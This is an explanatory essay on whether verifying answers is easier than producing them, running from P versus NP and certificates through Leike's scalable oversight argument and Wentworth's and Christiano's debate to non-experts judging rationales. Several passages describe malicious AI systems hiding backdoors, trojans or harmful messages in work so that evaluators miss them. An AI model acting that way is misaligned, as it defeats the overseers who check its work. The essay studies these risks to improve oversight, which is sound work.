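# Why checking a written rationale may not be easy for non-experts

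## What does it mean to say that checking is easier than finding?

Some questions take a long time to answer, even though a proposed answer can be checked quickly. For example, suppose we want to find a whole number, other than 1 and 8051, that divides 8051 exactly. The schoolbook method is trial division, where we divide by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on) until a division leaves no remainder. The first 22 primes fail, and the 23rd, 83, works because 8051 = 83 × 97. Someone checking the claim that 83 is a factor of 8051 needs to do only one division.

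The gap grows quickly with the size of the number. If a number is the product of two ten-digit primes, trial division has to test more than fifty million primes before it finds a factor. Checking the answer still takes a single division, which a patient person could do on paper. Faster methods exist, but no publicly known method for ordinary computers is fast on very large numbers, and RSA encryption depends on that.

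Plans for supervising AI systems often assume that checking an answer is easier than finding it. If so, people may be able to supervise systems that are better than they are at finding answers. People who argue this way often cite the P versus NP problem, an open question in theoretical computer science.

### P, NP and certificates

Complexity theorists study how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the length of the input. They usually count a method as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. If a method takes n³ steps, doubling the input's length multiplies the work by eight, whereas if it takes 2ⁿ steps, adding a single symbol doubles the work. Trial division does not run in polynomial time, because the length of its input is the number of digits, and every two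 extra digits multiply the worst-case number of divisions by nearly ten.

P and NP are classes of decision problems, which are problems with a yes-or-no answer. A problem is in P if some algorithm answers it correctly in polynomial time for every input. Factoring can be reworded as a decision problem by asking whether the number N has a factor greater than 1 and smaller than k. For N = 8051, the answer is yes when k = 90 and no when k = 80.

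A problem is in NP if there is an efficient verifier V such that x is a "yes" case exactly when some short string w makes V(x, w) accept. Here x is the input (for factoring, the pair N and k), and the verifier is a fixed procedure that runs in polynomial time. The string w is the certificate, which some authors call a witness. It counts as short if its length is at most some fixed power of the length of x. The words "exactly when" contain two separate requirements:

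- Completeness: every true claim has some certificate that the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: no certificate makes the verifier accept a false claim.

In the factoring problem, the certificate is the factor. The verifier confirms that w is greater than 1 and smaller than k, divides N by w, and accepts if there is no remainder. The verifier is complete because any factor of N in that range will pass, and it is sound because nothing will pass if N has no such factor. Soundness covers every possible string, so the check works regardless of who supplied the certificate or why. If a liar claims that 8051 has a factor below 80, any number they submit will either fall outside the range or leave a remainder.

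The definition is one-sided: it requires certificates for "yes" cases and none for "no" cases.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives a more social example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Somebody at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. A list of 300 names is a certificate, which the verifier checks by looking up whether each of the 44,850 pairs on it are friends. Fortnow adds that tens of thousands of problems, including colouring a map with three colours and planning a shortest tour through a list of cities, are equivalent to this one, so a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all.

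Every problem in P is also in NP, because a verifier can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. No one knows whether every problem in NP is also in P. If P = NP, every problem whose "yes" answers a machine can check efficiently with a certificate can also be solved efficiently without one. If P ≠ NP, some problems have answers that are efficient to check but not to find.

Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP. In Gasarch's three polls of researchers, the share who believed it rose from 61% in 2001 to 83% in 2011 and 88% in 2018. Nobody has published a proof, and experts disagree about how far off one is. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which concerns how many additions and multiplications are needed to compute certain polynomials. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) described it as a central algebraic analogue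 of P ≠ NP that theorists had considered a warm-up for proving P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported that, two days after the proofs appeared, Aaronson wrote that he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". The following week, Fortnow wrote that he expected no proof in his lifetime. Until there is a published proof, anyone who cites P ≠ NP in support of a plan is relying on a conjecture, though a very widely held one.

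### Why AI supervision needs the idea

Developers train language models partly on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of output they rate highly. This works only if the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones.

Jan Leike, who has worked on the problem at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, expects that condition to fail. In the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), he told Daniel Filan that RLHF will not scale because it assumes that people understand in detail what the system is doing. His talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023) sketched the problem as a graph. As AI progresses, systems can take on harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate does not rise with it. Leike expects RLHF to start failing around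 the point where the two lines cross. His example was a model that writes an entire code base with subtle bugs that a human reader will miss.

Past that point, people have to judge work that they could not have produced. They can supervise a range of tasks they cannot do if judging is easier than producing, but not if it is always as hard, since anyone able to judge the code could then have written it.

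Leike wants to extend that range with help from AI. He defines scalable oversight as a portfolio of techniques that use AI to assist human evaluation on difficult tasks. In one of these, recursive reward modelling, developers first train a system on tasks that people can evaluate unaided. That system then helps people evaluate harder tasks that they could not evaluate alone. In the code example, the assistant points out a suspicious line and an input on which the program goes wrong, and the person confirms that the bug is real, which is much less work than finding it. Systems trained on these harder tasks become the assistants for a third level. Leike acknowledged in the talk that, as the levels increase, people soon have trouble knowing when they can trust the assistant. Even the first level, though, requires evaluating to be easier than producing.

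### Leike's argument that "evaluation is easier than generation"

Leike had set out his reasons at length the year before, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). OpenAI's plan at the time was to build an AI system that does alignment research (research into making AI systems do what people intend) and to have people concentrate on evaluating its work. One of Leike's five reasons for thinking the plan would work was that evaluation is easier than generation. He called this a very general property that holds across many domains, and he supported it mostly with examples.

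He began with formal problems, writing that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP, which implies that checking is formally easier than finding for a large class of problems. He added that this also holds in practice for most of these problems, at least with the algorithms people have thought of. His examples include finding values that make a logical formula true and searching for proofs.

His next examples were sport and games. He argued that in any game worth watching, judging the play is easier than playing well, because spectators must be able to tell who is ahead and who is playing brilliantly, while the game must be hard enough for the best players to stand out. A football crowd can read the scoreboard, and a chess audience can count the pieces, though he granted that judging a chess position well can be difficult.

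Leike also used consumer products as an example. Comparing smartphones is far easier than building a better one, even on vague qualities such as how nice a phone is to hold. Food supplements were Leike's example of what happens when buyers cannot evaluate a product. Supplements often lack the benefits or the amount of active ingredient that their makers claim, and some contain unhealthy contaminants. Finding out takes expensive laboratory equipment, so most buyers cannot reliably judge quality, and low-quality products flood the market.

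He made an economic argument about employment. A company cannot put as much effort into evaluating a job as the employee puts into doing it. If this lower-effort evaluation were uninformative, promotions and firings would be mostly random, and companies that skipped evaluation would outcompete those that did it. He did not claim that companies evaluate employees perfectly.

Leike gave numbers only for his academic example. He conceded that research is notoriously difficult to evaluate, that non-experts often decide what gets funded, and that researchers over-optimise measures such as citation counts. He then cited a well-known experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, on how consistently reviewers judge papers. Review committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, and on 94% for accepting papers rated highly enough for a talk or a spotlight. People who labelled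 data for OpenAI agreed with one another about 70–80% of the time. Leike estimated that writing a paper for the conference takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews at three hours each take 12. He found the committees' agreement remarkable given that writing took about a hundred times more effort than reviewing. He left open whether NeurIPS papers advance knowledge, and claimed only that checking is easier than finding for the task of writing a paper that gets in.

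Leike also listed tasks for which the property fails. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a given squiggle is your signature. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether a block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very difficult. When he repeated these exceptions in the 2023 talk, an audience member pointed out that digital signatures do have the property, because they are very hard to produce without the secret key and everyone can verify them. Leike's answer to the exceptions was that what matters is whether the property fails for the things we care about.

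His caveats bear more directly on supervision. One is that adversarial inputs, meaning work constructed to mislead the evaluator, may be much harder to evaluate than honest work, though perhaps still easier to evaluate than to generate. In his hypothetical example, an evaluator reads a malicious system's training code without knowing that someone can plant a backdoor in a model (a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off) by controlling only the randomness in its training. The evaluator could then miss the flaw.

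Checking may also stop being easier than finding when the evaluator can't get feedback from the world. For example, people who fear that a piece of code contains a trojan cannot run it to see what happens. Leike thought it might then be easier to rewrite the code from scratch than to find a hidden flaw. He cited Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide interesting questions about what an arbitrary program will do.

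Leike also answered an objection about prime numbers. An AI system can easily claim that a huge number is prime, but if the claim is false, an opponent may find it far harder to refute it by finding a divisor. Leike replied that fast statistical tests for primality exist, and that people can learn how these work and accept the result as sufficient evidence. He was more worried about a system with a reliable "intuition" that it cannot articulate or support. In that case, he wrote, an assistant can point out that the evidence is missing, and people would have to reject the work even if it was correct. He accepted this as a drawback of the method, possibly a substantial one.

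Leike thought his examples strongly suggest, but do not prove, that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce. He added that it would be bad news even without AI if this were false. A human who solved the alignment problem could not convince anyone else of the solution, and every developer would have to rediscover it.

The idea was still central to Leike's thinking two years later. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) described supervision as a series of yes-or-no judgements for which nobody has the correct answers, such as whether a statement is true or whether an agent harmed somebody during a long run of actions. He said the common theme of scalable oversight is that evaluation "should be easier than generation". The person evaluating then has the easier job, and so does an AI assisting that person, which makes the assistant easier to evaluate.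 He was firmer about alignment research, claiming that evaluating it is easier than generating it.

Much of what people will have to check is unlike a factor or a football score. For example, an AI system may answer a question about a medicine or a contract and add a rationale, a written explanation in ordinary language that is meant to support the answer. The checker, who judges whether the answer or the rationale is right, is often a non-expert, someone who could not reliably have answered the question unaided. P ≠ NP is a narrower claim than Leike's general principle, and there is no fixed procedure for accepting or rejecting a rationale. The claim that checking is easier than finding may therefore not carry over to a non-expert reading a rationale.

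## Does complexity theory show that checking is easier in general?

P ≠ NP is a conjecture about problems in NP, and a problem belongs to NP only if its "yes" answers are easy to check. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that people who think a lot about P versus NP often forget this and come away believing that checking is easier than finding in general. It is easier to check a solution to a set of equations than to solve them, and easier to check a password than to guess it, but these examples come from a class that excludes every problem whose solutions are hard to check. They support only what Wentworth called "rather a less impressive claim", that checking is easier than finding among problems for which checking is easy.

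Even this version is slightly stronger than the mathematics supports. NP includes every problem in P, so P ≠ NP means only that some problems in NP have no efficient algorithm. P ≠ NP is also a statement about the worst case. Programs that search for values that make a logical formula true often succeed on very large formulas, although nobody has a method that is fast on all of them.

Leike's sentence about P ≠ NP is roughly consistent with these limits. He claimed a formal gap only for a large class of problems, so his general principle needs other support.

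### A program that halts

Wentworth also gave an example in which finding is easier than checking. A program halts if it eventually stops running. Writing a program that halts is trivial, such as a single line that prints "hello", but no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

The proof goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. Suppose a procedure H could correctly report, for any program and any input, whether the program halts on that input. We could then use H to build a program D that reads the text of any program p and runs H to find out whether p halts when given its own text as input. D then does the opposite of what H reports, looping forever if H reports that p halts and halting if H reports that p runs forever. If we run D on its own text, D does the opposite of what H reports about D. H is therefore wrong about D, which contradicts the assumption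 that H is always correct, so H cannot exist.

It is still easy to tell whether many individual programs halt, such as one that prints "hello". A harder case is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first that is not the sum of two primes. It halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have been trying to settle the conjecture since 1742.

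Some readers of Wentworth's post objected that he had changed the meaning of "finding". With equations and passwords, finding means solving a problem someone else set. In the halting example, it means making up any object with the required property. One commenter thought semiprimes, which are products of two primes, made a better example. Anyone can produce 8051 by multiplying 83 by 97, but someone given only 8051 has to factor it to confirm that it is a semiprime.

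The objection is fair as a point about P and NP, but supervision often resembles the halting example. An AI system that writes a program can choose any of the programs that might do the job, and a person then has to check whichever one it produced.

### Asking for a proof

Other commenters replied that the programmer should have supplied a proof. A verifier for a problem in NP receives a certificate along with the claim, whereas Wentworth's checker receives only the program. If the program halts after a million steps, the programmer can say so, and the checker can run it that long to confirm. If it would run for longer than anyone can wait, the programmer needs a shorter argument, perhaps that a counter falls by one on each pass through the loop and the program stops when the counter reaches zero. One commenter noted that deciding whether a program computes a given function is an unsolvable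 problem, but checking a formal proof that it does is easy.

On this view, a checker can always keep checking easy by rejecting any program whose proof is too hard to check. The commenter who proposed this admitted that it makes checking easy "somewhat tautologically". It also makes the checker incomplete, because it will reject some programs that do halt but for which nobody has a proof it can follow.

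Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, gave a more general reply. P and NP are classes of decision problems, she pointed out, and a decision problem does not come with one fixed proof system. If we may choose any proof system that is sound and complete, checking need never be harder than finding. Her argument runs as follows:

- Take any verifier V₁ for the problem, and let A be an algorithm that finds a certificate for V₁ whenever one exists and otherwise reports that there is none.
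- Build a second verifier, V₂, which ignores whatever certificate it receives and runs A on the input.
- V₂ accepts if A finds a certificate and rejects if A reports that there is none.

V₂ accepts exactly the true claims, and running it takes no more work than using A to find a certificate. Kosoy added that this is only the trivial part, that P is contained in NP. The substantial part, which depends on P ≠ NP, is that for some problems checking a certificate is tractable in some proof system, but finding one is intractable in every proof system.

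Kosoy's reply is correct, but it doesn't help a non-expert much. V₂ checks an answer by working it out again from scratch, so the guarantee holds only for a checker who can run A, which a non-expert can't do. The theorem compares finding and checking for the same reasoner, whereas in supervision a capable system finds the answer and a less capable person checks it. The guarantee doesn't apply to the halting example, because no algorithm A always finishes with the right report.

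### Sending back unclear cases

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, was less interested in formal complexity classes. In the comments on Wentworth's post, he wrote that everyday life gives most people the intuition that checking is easier. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into committing it. Such cases matter because they resemble the work we would want to delegate to AI.

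Christiano thought the halting example showed only that borderline cases can be hard to judge. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall, a twelve-inch pile is easy to make and easy to check. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require very precise instruments, but he can ask for a taller one. Likewise, if he asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, he can tell the author to try again.

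Programmers already do something like this. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* notes that proving what code does is very hard in extreme cases, but that much real code is simple enough to verify with ordinary methods. A program that crashes only if Goldbach's conjecture is false is bad code, and a reviewer should reject it.

Wentworth answered that sending work back helps only when the checker can see that it is unclear, and an adversary looks for flawed work that seems fine. He also thought the everyday examples depended on low standards. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, he argued, because reviewers do not have to catch every problem. If missing one carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers either if including an error carried the same penalty. He thought a meaningful chance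 of catching fraud is enough for delegating work to AI.

How likely a check must be to catch an error depends on what happens when it misses one. A company that catches a third of padded expense claims can deter most of them, but someone relying on one explanation to decide whether to take a medicine needs a more reliable check, because a single missed error could harm them.

Christiano accepted that checking arbitrary software for security is much harder than writing secure software, because an attacker can hide one flaw in one place while the defender has to watch everywhere. His solution was to apply the principle that checking is easier again, this time to claims about flaws. He argued that finding a security flaw is very hard but confirming a correct claim that one exists is usually easy, and he expected AI systems to help by making such claims. He asked for an example of a vulnerability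 that remains hard to confirm after somebody has pointed it out.

Wentworth doubted that the lack of examples proved much, because people would mostly fail to notice them even if they were common. He considered juries notoriously unreliable, which suggested to him that an ordinary juror can be unable to confirm a hole in one lawyer's case even after the other lawyer exposes it. Another commenter thought that unclear instructions, or jurors who ignore them, might explain the unreliability better.

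Christiano suggested searching for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to recognise, or using software, where someone can settle an argument about a vulnerability by carrying out the attack. He had read some entries from the underhanded C contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. His impression was that laypeople could recognise the flaws relatively easily once somebody pointed out the attack, but he reported no trial with laypeople.

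### "There is a flaw" and "there is no flaw"

One commenter asked Christiano where his method would end. An AI system points out a problem, people fix it, and the system points out another. At some point, people want to hear that the code does exactly what they asked, but confirming each reported problem does not give them the reason they need to believe it.

The two kinds of claim differ in logical form. "This program has a flaw" is true if the program goes wrong on at least one input, so a single example proves it. "This program has no flaw" is true only if the program behaves correctly on every input, and a thousand successful tests don't rule out a failure on the next input. Ordinary answers differ in the same way. If an adviser tells a tenant that clause 14 lets the landlord raise the rent, the tenant can start by reading clause 14. If the adviser says that nothing in the contract does,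 the tenant has to read the whole contract and rule out every clause, alone and in combination.

A problem is in co-NP if its "no" cases have short certificates that an efficient verifier can check. In Fortnow's Facebook problem, a list of 300 names proves that a group of 300 mutual friends exists. To prove that no such group exists, you would need a short argument that rules out every possible group, and nobody has found a form of argument that always works. Most complexity theorists believe that no such form exists and that NP and co-NP are different classes.

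The belief that NP and co-NP differ is stronger than P ≠ NP. If P were equal to NP, an efficient algorithm could answer every NP problem, "yes" and "no" cases alike, and NP and co-NP would be the same. A proof that NP and co-NP differ would therefore also prove P ≠ NP, but nobody has shown the reverse. P ≠ NP does not support the conclusion that "no flaw" claims are easy to check.

Some "no" claims do have good certificates. For example, the certificate for the claim that 8051 has no factor between 1 and 80 is the complete list of its prime factors, 83 and 97. The verifier multiplies them and confirms with an efficient test that both are prime. Every factor of 8051 greater than 1 is a product of primes from this list, so none can be smaller than 83. Here a fact about the structure of numbers rules out all the candidates at once. Arguments about contracts or medicines can rarely rely on a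 comparable fact.

One of Wentworth's commenters applied the distinction to plans. Checking that a plan contains no hidden, harmful message is more like a co-NP problem than an NP one, since seeing the plan does not make it easy to confirm that no message is there. Checking whether a series of actions is the first half of a strategy for taking over the world may be harder still. The commenter compared it to problems in PSPACE, a class that includes working out who wins various board games when both sides play perfectly.

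Security researchers and programmers have long worked with the same asymmetry. Schneier's *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* quotes a paper by Cormac Herley, who argues that observation can show that a system is insecure but can never show that an arbitrary system is secure. Luu's *Testing v. informal reasoning* discusses the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Luu objects to people who conclude from it that informal reasoning matters more than testing, and reasoning about code can also miss cases.

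The examples people choose often depend on the kind of claim they have in mind. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei claims only that *some* tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. One of his examples is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, while checking that it works properly is quick. It is quick to check that photographs load and buttons respond, but not that the site has no security holes, because a user clicking through the pages would see no difference.

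### Choosing a refrigerator

Many of the questions that people ask have no definite criterion for a right answer. The problems discussed so far all had one, even where nobody could apply it. In a discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a later post by Wentworth, he asked which refrigerator would be best for him according to his long-term values. To treat this as a problem in NP, he would have to write down a formula whose variables can be set to make it true exactly when a given fridge is the best one, and he had no idea how to do that. Even a perfect simulation of himself would not help, because neither what he says he values nor what he buys is the same as his long-term values.

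Wentworth then supposed that an AI system gave him a mathematical proof that a certain fridge was the best for him. The proof would have to start from assumptions about his values, and he does not understand his values well enough to tell whether those assumptions are right. So he could confirm every step and still not know whether to buy the fridge.

He took this to show that most real-world problems lie outside NP. Another commenter thought he was using "problem" in two senses. In complexity theory, a problem is a precisely stated computational task, such as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true. That task is probably outside NP, but it can be done slowly by trying every assignment and counting those that work. Nobody can describe even a slow method for choosing the best fridge. If Wentworth had an efficient function that gave each fridge its correct score, the problem would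 be in P, since he could score all the fridges and take the highest. Without a criterion for "best", the choice isn't a problem in the formal sense, so it has no complexity class and P ≠ NP does not apply to it.

The commenter's version is more precise, and it weakens the analogy further. A faster computer or a better certificate might make a hard formal problem tractable, but a missing criterion has to come from the person. Software buyers face the same problem. In Wentworth's example, a contractor returns a large piece of code. Formal tools can in principle confirm that the code does what the customer wants, but stating what the customer wants in a formal language can take as much work as writing the code. *The Verification Horizon*, a 2026 paper on training coding agents, similarly argues that every verifier developers can build is only a proxy for what people intend, and that those intentions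 are themselves underspecified.

### How far the everyday evidence goes

Leike's principle could still hold as a generalisation about ordinary life, which is where most of his examples came from. Wentworth suspected that such examples are a biased sample. People prefer to outsource work that is easy to check, so most of the work they see others outsource is easy to check. Leike's claim about games is explicitly selective in this way, since it covers only games "worth watching".

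Spectators also have a lot of help in telling who is winning. A football crowd knows who is ahead because the rules define winning as scoring more goals, officials decide what counts as a goal, and a scoreboard displays the total. Someone who reads 2–1 on the board is relying on a referee's offside decisions, which they might not have been able to make themselves. In sports without a simple count, such as gymnastics, organisers pay trained judges.

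Smartphones are a better example for Leike, because ordinary buyers compare them but could not build one. Wentworth disputes how much the buyers learn. He claims that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find that it made his life worse in some way he had not noticed, and that fixing the fault would have been worth the cost. In his example, his chair and screen hold his head at a bad angle while he sits at a desk. He adjusts without thinking, his neck gets sore much later, and he then has to work out the cause. Buyers who do not know what to look for cannot reward companies for avoiding such faults. Wentworth's evidence is his own experience with household goods, and another commenter reported mostly learning good things when researching popular products.

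A commenter who shares Christiano's view replied that Wentworth had attacked the wrong claim, because checking can be easier than finding and still be hard. A fridge with hidden faults would be a counterexample only if building a better fridge from scratch were easier than noticing the faults. This answers Wentworth's objection, but it also shows that the claim gives non-experts little assurance that they can check an answer. If an expert needs a year to find an answer and a month to check it, checking is twelve times easier but still beyond a layperson's ability.

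Leike's argument about employment has a similar gap. Companies gain from evaluating staff as long as the evaluations are better than chance, because companies make many decisions and can correct some of them later. A reader with one rationale and one decision to make needs a more reliable check.

In the NeurIPS experiment, two committees agreed on 77% of papers, but much of that agreement could arise by chance. The conference accepts about a quarter of submissions. At that rate, two committees choosing at random would both accept 6.25% of papers and both reject 56.25%, so they would agree on 62.5%. A committee that rejected every paper would agree with a real one on 75%.

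The disagreement rate is higher among accepted papers. If each committee accepts 25% of papers and they disagree on 23%, then each accepts 11.5% that the other rejects, and both accept 13.5%. A paper that one committee accepted therefore had about a 54% chance of being accepted by the other. That is well above the 25% expected from random choice, so the reviewers were detecting something, but the other committee would have rejected nearly half of the accepted papers.

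Leike's figure of 94% for talks and spotlights needs the same correction if it counts the many papers that neither committee selected for a talk or spotlight. Two committees that each selected 3% of papers at random would agree on about 94% of all papers.

Agreement between committees also doesn't show that their decisions are correct. Suppose that each paper has a right decision. Whenever the committees disagree, one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least 11.5%. Their agreement sets no useful upper limit on error, because both may prefer fashionable topics or miss the same flaw in a proof. If their mistakes were independent, two committees that were each right about 87% of papers would agree on 77% of them, but so would two that were each right about only 13%. Accuracy that low is implausible, but ruling it out takes evidence other than agreement.

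Leike avoided part of this difficulty by limiting his claim to the task of writing a paper that gets accepted. The committee's decision is the criterion for that task, so a committee can be inconsistent, but it can't be wrong by an outside standard. Whether the paper is good is a separate question. *LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) lists the quality of academic papers among the things that take a lot of effort to verify, along with the soundness of human-written proofs and whether code meets its specification.

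The reviewers were also experts, and many had written papers of the kind they were judging. Leike compares their 12 hours of reading with 1,000 hours of writing without counting the years of training they relied on. A non-expert with the same 12 hours would have to start by learning the field.

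## What does a certificate have that a written rationale lacks?

Someone who relies on a certificate can know much less than a conference reviewer. Some software libraries take advantage of this by returning a certificate with each answer and checking the certificate with a short, separate program.

For example, suppose a program reports that 18 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, the largest number that divides both exactly. It is easy to confirm that 18 divides both, since 252 = 14 × 18 and 198 = 11 × 18, but a larger number might too. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) describes an algorithm that also returns two whole numbers, s and t, for which s × 252 + t × 198 = 18. Here s = 4 and t = −5 work, because 1,008 − 990 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which is 18,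 so no common divisor can be larger than 18.

The verifier only has to do a few lines of arithmetic. Mathematicians have proved, for all whole numbers, that an answer which passes these checks is correct, so a user who could not follow that proof can still rely on the result. Alkassar and colleagues write that how the answer and certificate came about "is of no concern to the user".

The user still has to trust the verifier. LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms, includes one that pairs up as many linked points in a network as possible, using each point at most once. The algorithm and its implementation take 15 pages to describe, while the verifier fits on one. When Alkassar and colleagues tried to prove the verifier correct, they found that it never checked whether the paired points were linked. Experts can find and fix such a mistake once, and everyone who uses the verifier benefits.

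Some verifiers are longer. *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (2026) describes one of 9,921 lines, which checks automatic rewrites of programs in Scratch, a visual programming language. The verifier derives every fact it relies on, so bugs in the software that proposes the rewrites cannot make it accept a bad one. It rejects any rewrite it cannot confirm is correct, including some that are correct. Even so, an audit found that it had accepted some rewrites it should have rejected.

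### A positive test

Compare the certificate for 18 with this rationale:

> The test detects 95% of cases. It gives a false alarm in 5% of healthy people. She tested positive. So she almost certainly has the disease.

Whether she probably has the disease depends on how common it is among the people who take the test. Suppose that 1% of them are ill, and that 10,000 people take it:

- 100 people are ill, and 95 of them test positive.
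- 9,900 people are healthy, and 495 of them test positive.

That makes 590 positive results, of which 95 belong to people who are ill. Her chance of having the disease is therefore 95 in 590, or about 16%. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(ill, given a positive test) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.0095 / 0.0590 ≈ 0.16

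The positive result is real evidence, since it raises her chance of being ill from 1% to 16%, but she is still probably healthy. If 20% of those tested were ill, her chance would be about 83%. The result would make her 99% likely to be ill only if she had been about 84% likely to be ill before the test.

To check the rationale, a reader has to know how the figures combine, and most people do not. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which about 4% of participants solved problems like this one when the figures were percentages, and about 24% when they were counts of people. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* cites research in which clinicians reached the right answer in only 10% of cases and often confused the chance that a patient who tests positive is ill with the share of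 ill people the test detects.

*Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reports that training helps and that mathematically trained people can do well even with percentages. People in these studies had to calculate an answer, which may be harder than checking one. But they were also given the illness rate, which the rationale above leaves out.

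The reader also has to take the 95% and the 5% on trust. Checking them would take a trial on people for whom doctors had already established, by another method, whether they had the disease. Even figures from a good trial may not apply to this woman. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* explains that a test developed on hospital patients with a suspected disease typically detects a smaller share of cases, and gives fewer false alarms, when doctors use it to screen people in primary care.

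Finally, the reader has to notice that the illness rate is missing. Nothing in the four sentences draws attention to the gap, and the conclusion matches what many people already believe. *Bayesian versus diagnostic information in physician-patient communication* notes that people often assume a positive result makes disease highly probable.

The missing figure can greatly change the answer. *Doctor, what does my positive test mean?* gives the example of a common prenatal screening test for chromosomal abnormalities. The abnormalities affect about 1 in 1,000 pregnancies at age 20 and 1 in 38 at age 42, so the chance that a positive result is correct rises from 2% at 20 to 34% at 42. A doctor could give a 20-year-old and a 42-year-old the same rationale without mentioning age.

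The problem also arises with newer tests. *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics* gives figures for an AI-assisted heart test that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in 79% of people who have it and correctly clears 79.5% of people who don't. Among 1,000 people aged 50, about 5 have the condition. The test flags 4 of them along with 204 people without it, so only about 2% of its positive results are correct.

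### Six differences

The table compares the certificate for 18 with the rationale about the positive test.

| Property | Certificate | Rationale |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed, public verifier | Anyone can run the same arithmetic checks. | Each reader chooses what to check and when to stop. |
| A precisely stated claim | "Greatest common divisor" has one definition. | "Almost certainly" might mean 90% or 99.9%. |
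| Self-containedness | The verifier needs only the numbers and its own rules. | The reader has to supply the illness rate and the method of combining the figures. |
| Bounded length | Two numbers, about as short as the inputs, are enough. | The text is short, but the support it needs has no clear limit. |
| Soundness against any author | No choice of s and t makes a wrong answer pass. | A careless or dishonest author can make a wrong answer look right. |
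| The same verdict from every checker | Everyone who does the arithmetic correctly agrees. | A statistician may reject what other readers accept. |

The limit on a certificate's length matters because it also limits the work of checking. A rationale, however, is often short because its author leaves out what they assume readers know or will accept. Reading that a test detects 95% of cases takes a second, but confirming it could mean finding the trial, working out how the researchers decided who was ill, and asking whether the people in the trial resembled the patient in question. The reader would also have to judge the documents that supply those answers.

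Users of a certificate can ignore who wrote it because certificates are sound, but readers of a rationale have good reason to care about its author. A doctor who writes the four sentences may have examined the woman, found other symptoms and already concluded that she was likely to be ill. The same sentences deserve less trust on the website of a company that sells the test.

### Bad reasoning and right answers

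An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. A checker who has judged whether a rationale is valid still has to judge whether the answer is correct, because a valid argument with a false premise can have a false conclusion, and an invalid argument can reach a true one by luck.

Suppose the answer is that the woman has the disease. The rationale is invalid, because its premises can all be true when most people who test positive are healthy. But 95 of the 590 people who test positive are ill, so the same rationale would lead to the right answer for about one in six of them.

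Now suppose the author had written, "This test never gives a false alarm. She tested positive. So she has the disease." This argument is valid, but its first premise is false, and she may well be healthy.

When evidence is uncertain, true premises and correct arithmetic can still lead to a wrong answer. A doctor who works out the 16% and concludes that the woman is probably healthy has reasoned well. But if the doctor must answer yes or no and says she is healthy, that answer will be wrong for the 95 people who are ill.

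A certificate that passes the verifier's check proves the claim, but the claim may still be true if the certificate fails. For example, the verifier would reject 89 as proof that 8051 has a factor between 1 and 90, even though 83 is such a factor. A flawed rationale can also have a true conclusion, but finding no flaw in a rationale doesn't prove its conclusion.

### What happens when only the rationale changes

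Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, tested how much a bad rationale affects a checker's verdict on an answer. The checkers were language models, mainly DeepSeek's V4 Flash. Zhang and Wu used 400 questions that require combining facts from several passages of text. For each question, they gave the checker the same passages and the same proposed answer, and changed only the rationale. The checker saw one of the following:

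- no rationale
- the original rationale, which another call to the model had written
- a harmless paraphrase of it
- a version with a key name, date, place or relation swapped for a wrong one
- a version altered to point to a different answer

The checker then returned a final answer and a yes-or-no verdict on whether the evidence supported it. Good rationales changed the accuracy of the final answers by at most one percentage point compared with no rationale. Replacing the original rationale with a corrupted version changed the verdict in 34–55% of cases, depending on the set of questions and the type of corruption, while replacing it with a harmless paraphrase changed the verdict in 1–4%. Corrupted rationales changed the final answer less often, in 2–30% of cases.

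Part of the effect came from instructing the checker to examine the rationale as well as the answer. When the checker was asked only about the answer, corrupted rationales still changed the verdict in 10–22% of cases, while paraphrases changed it in at most 2.5%.

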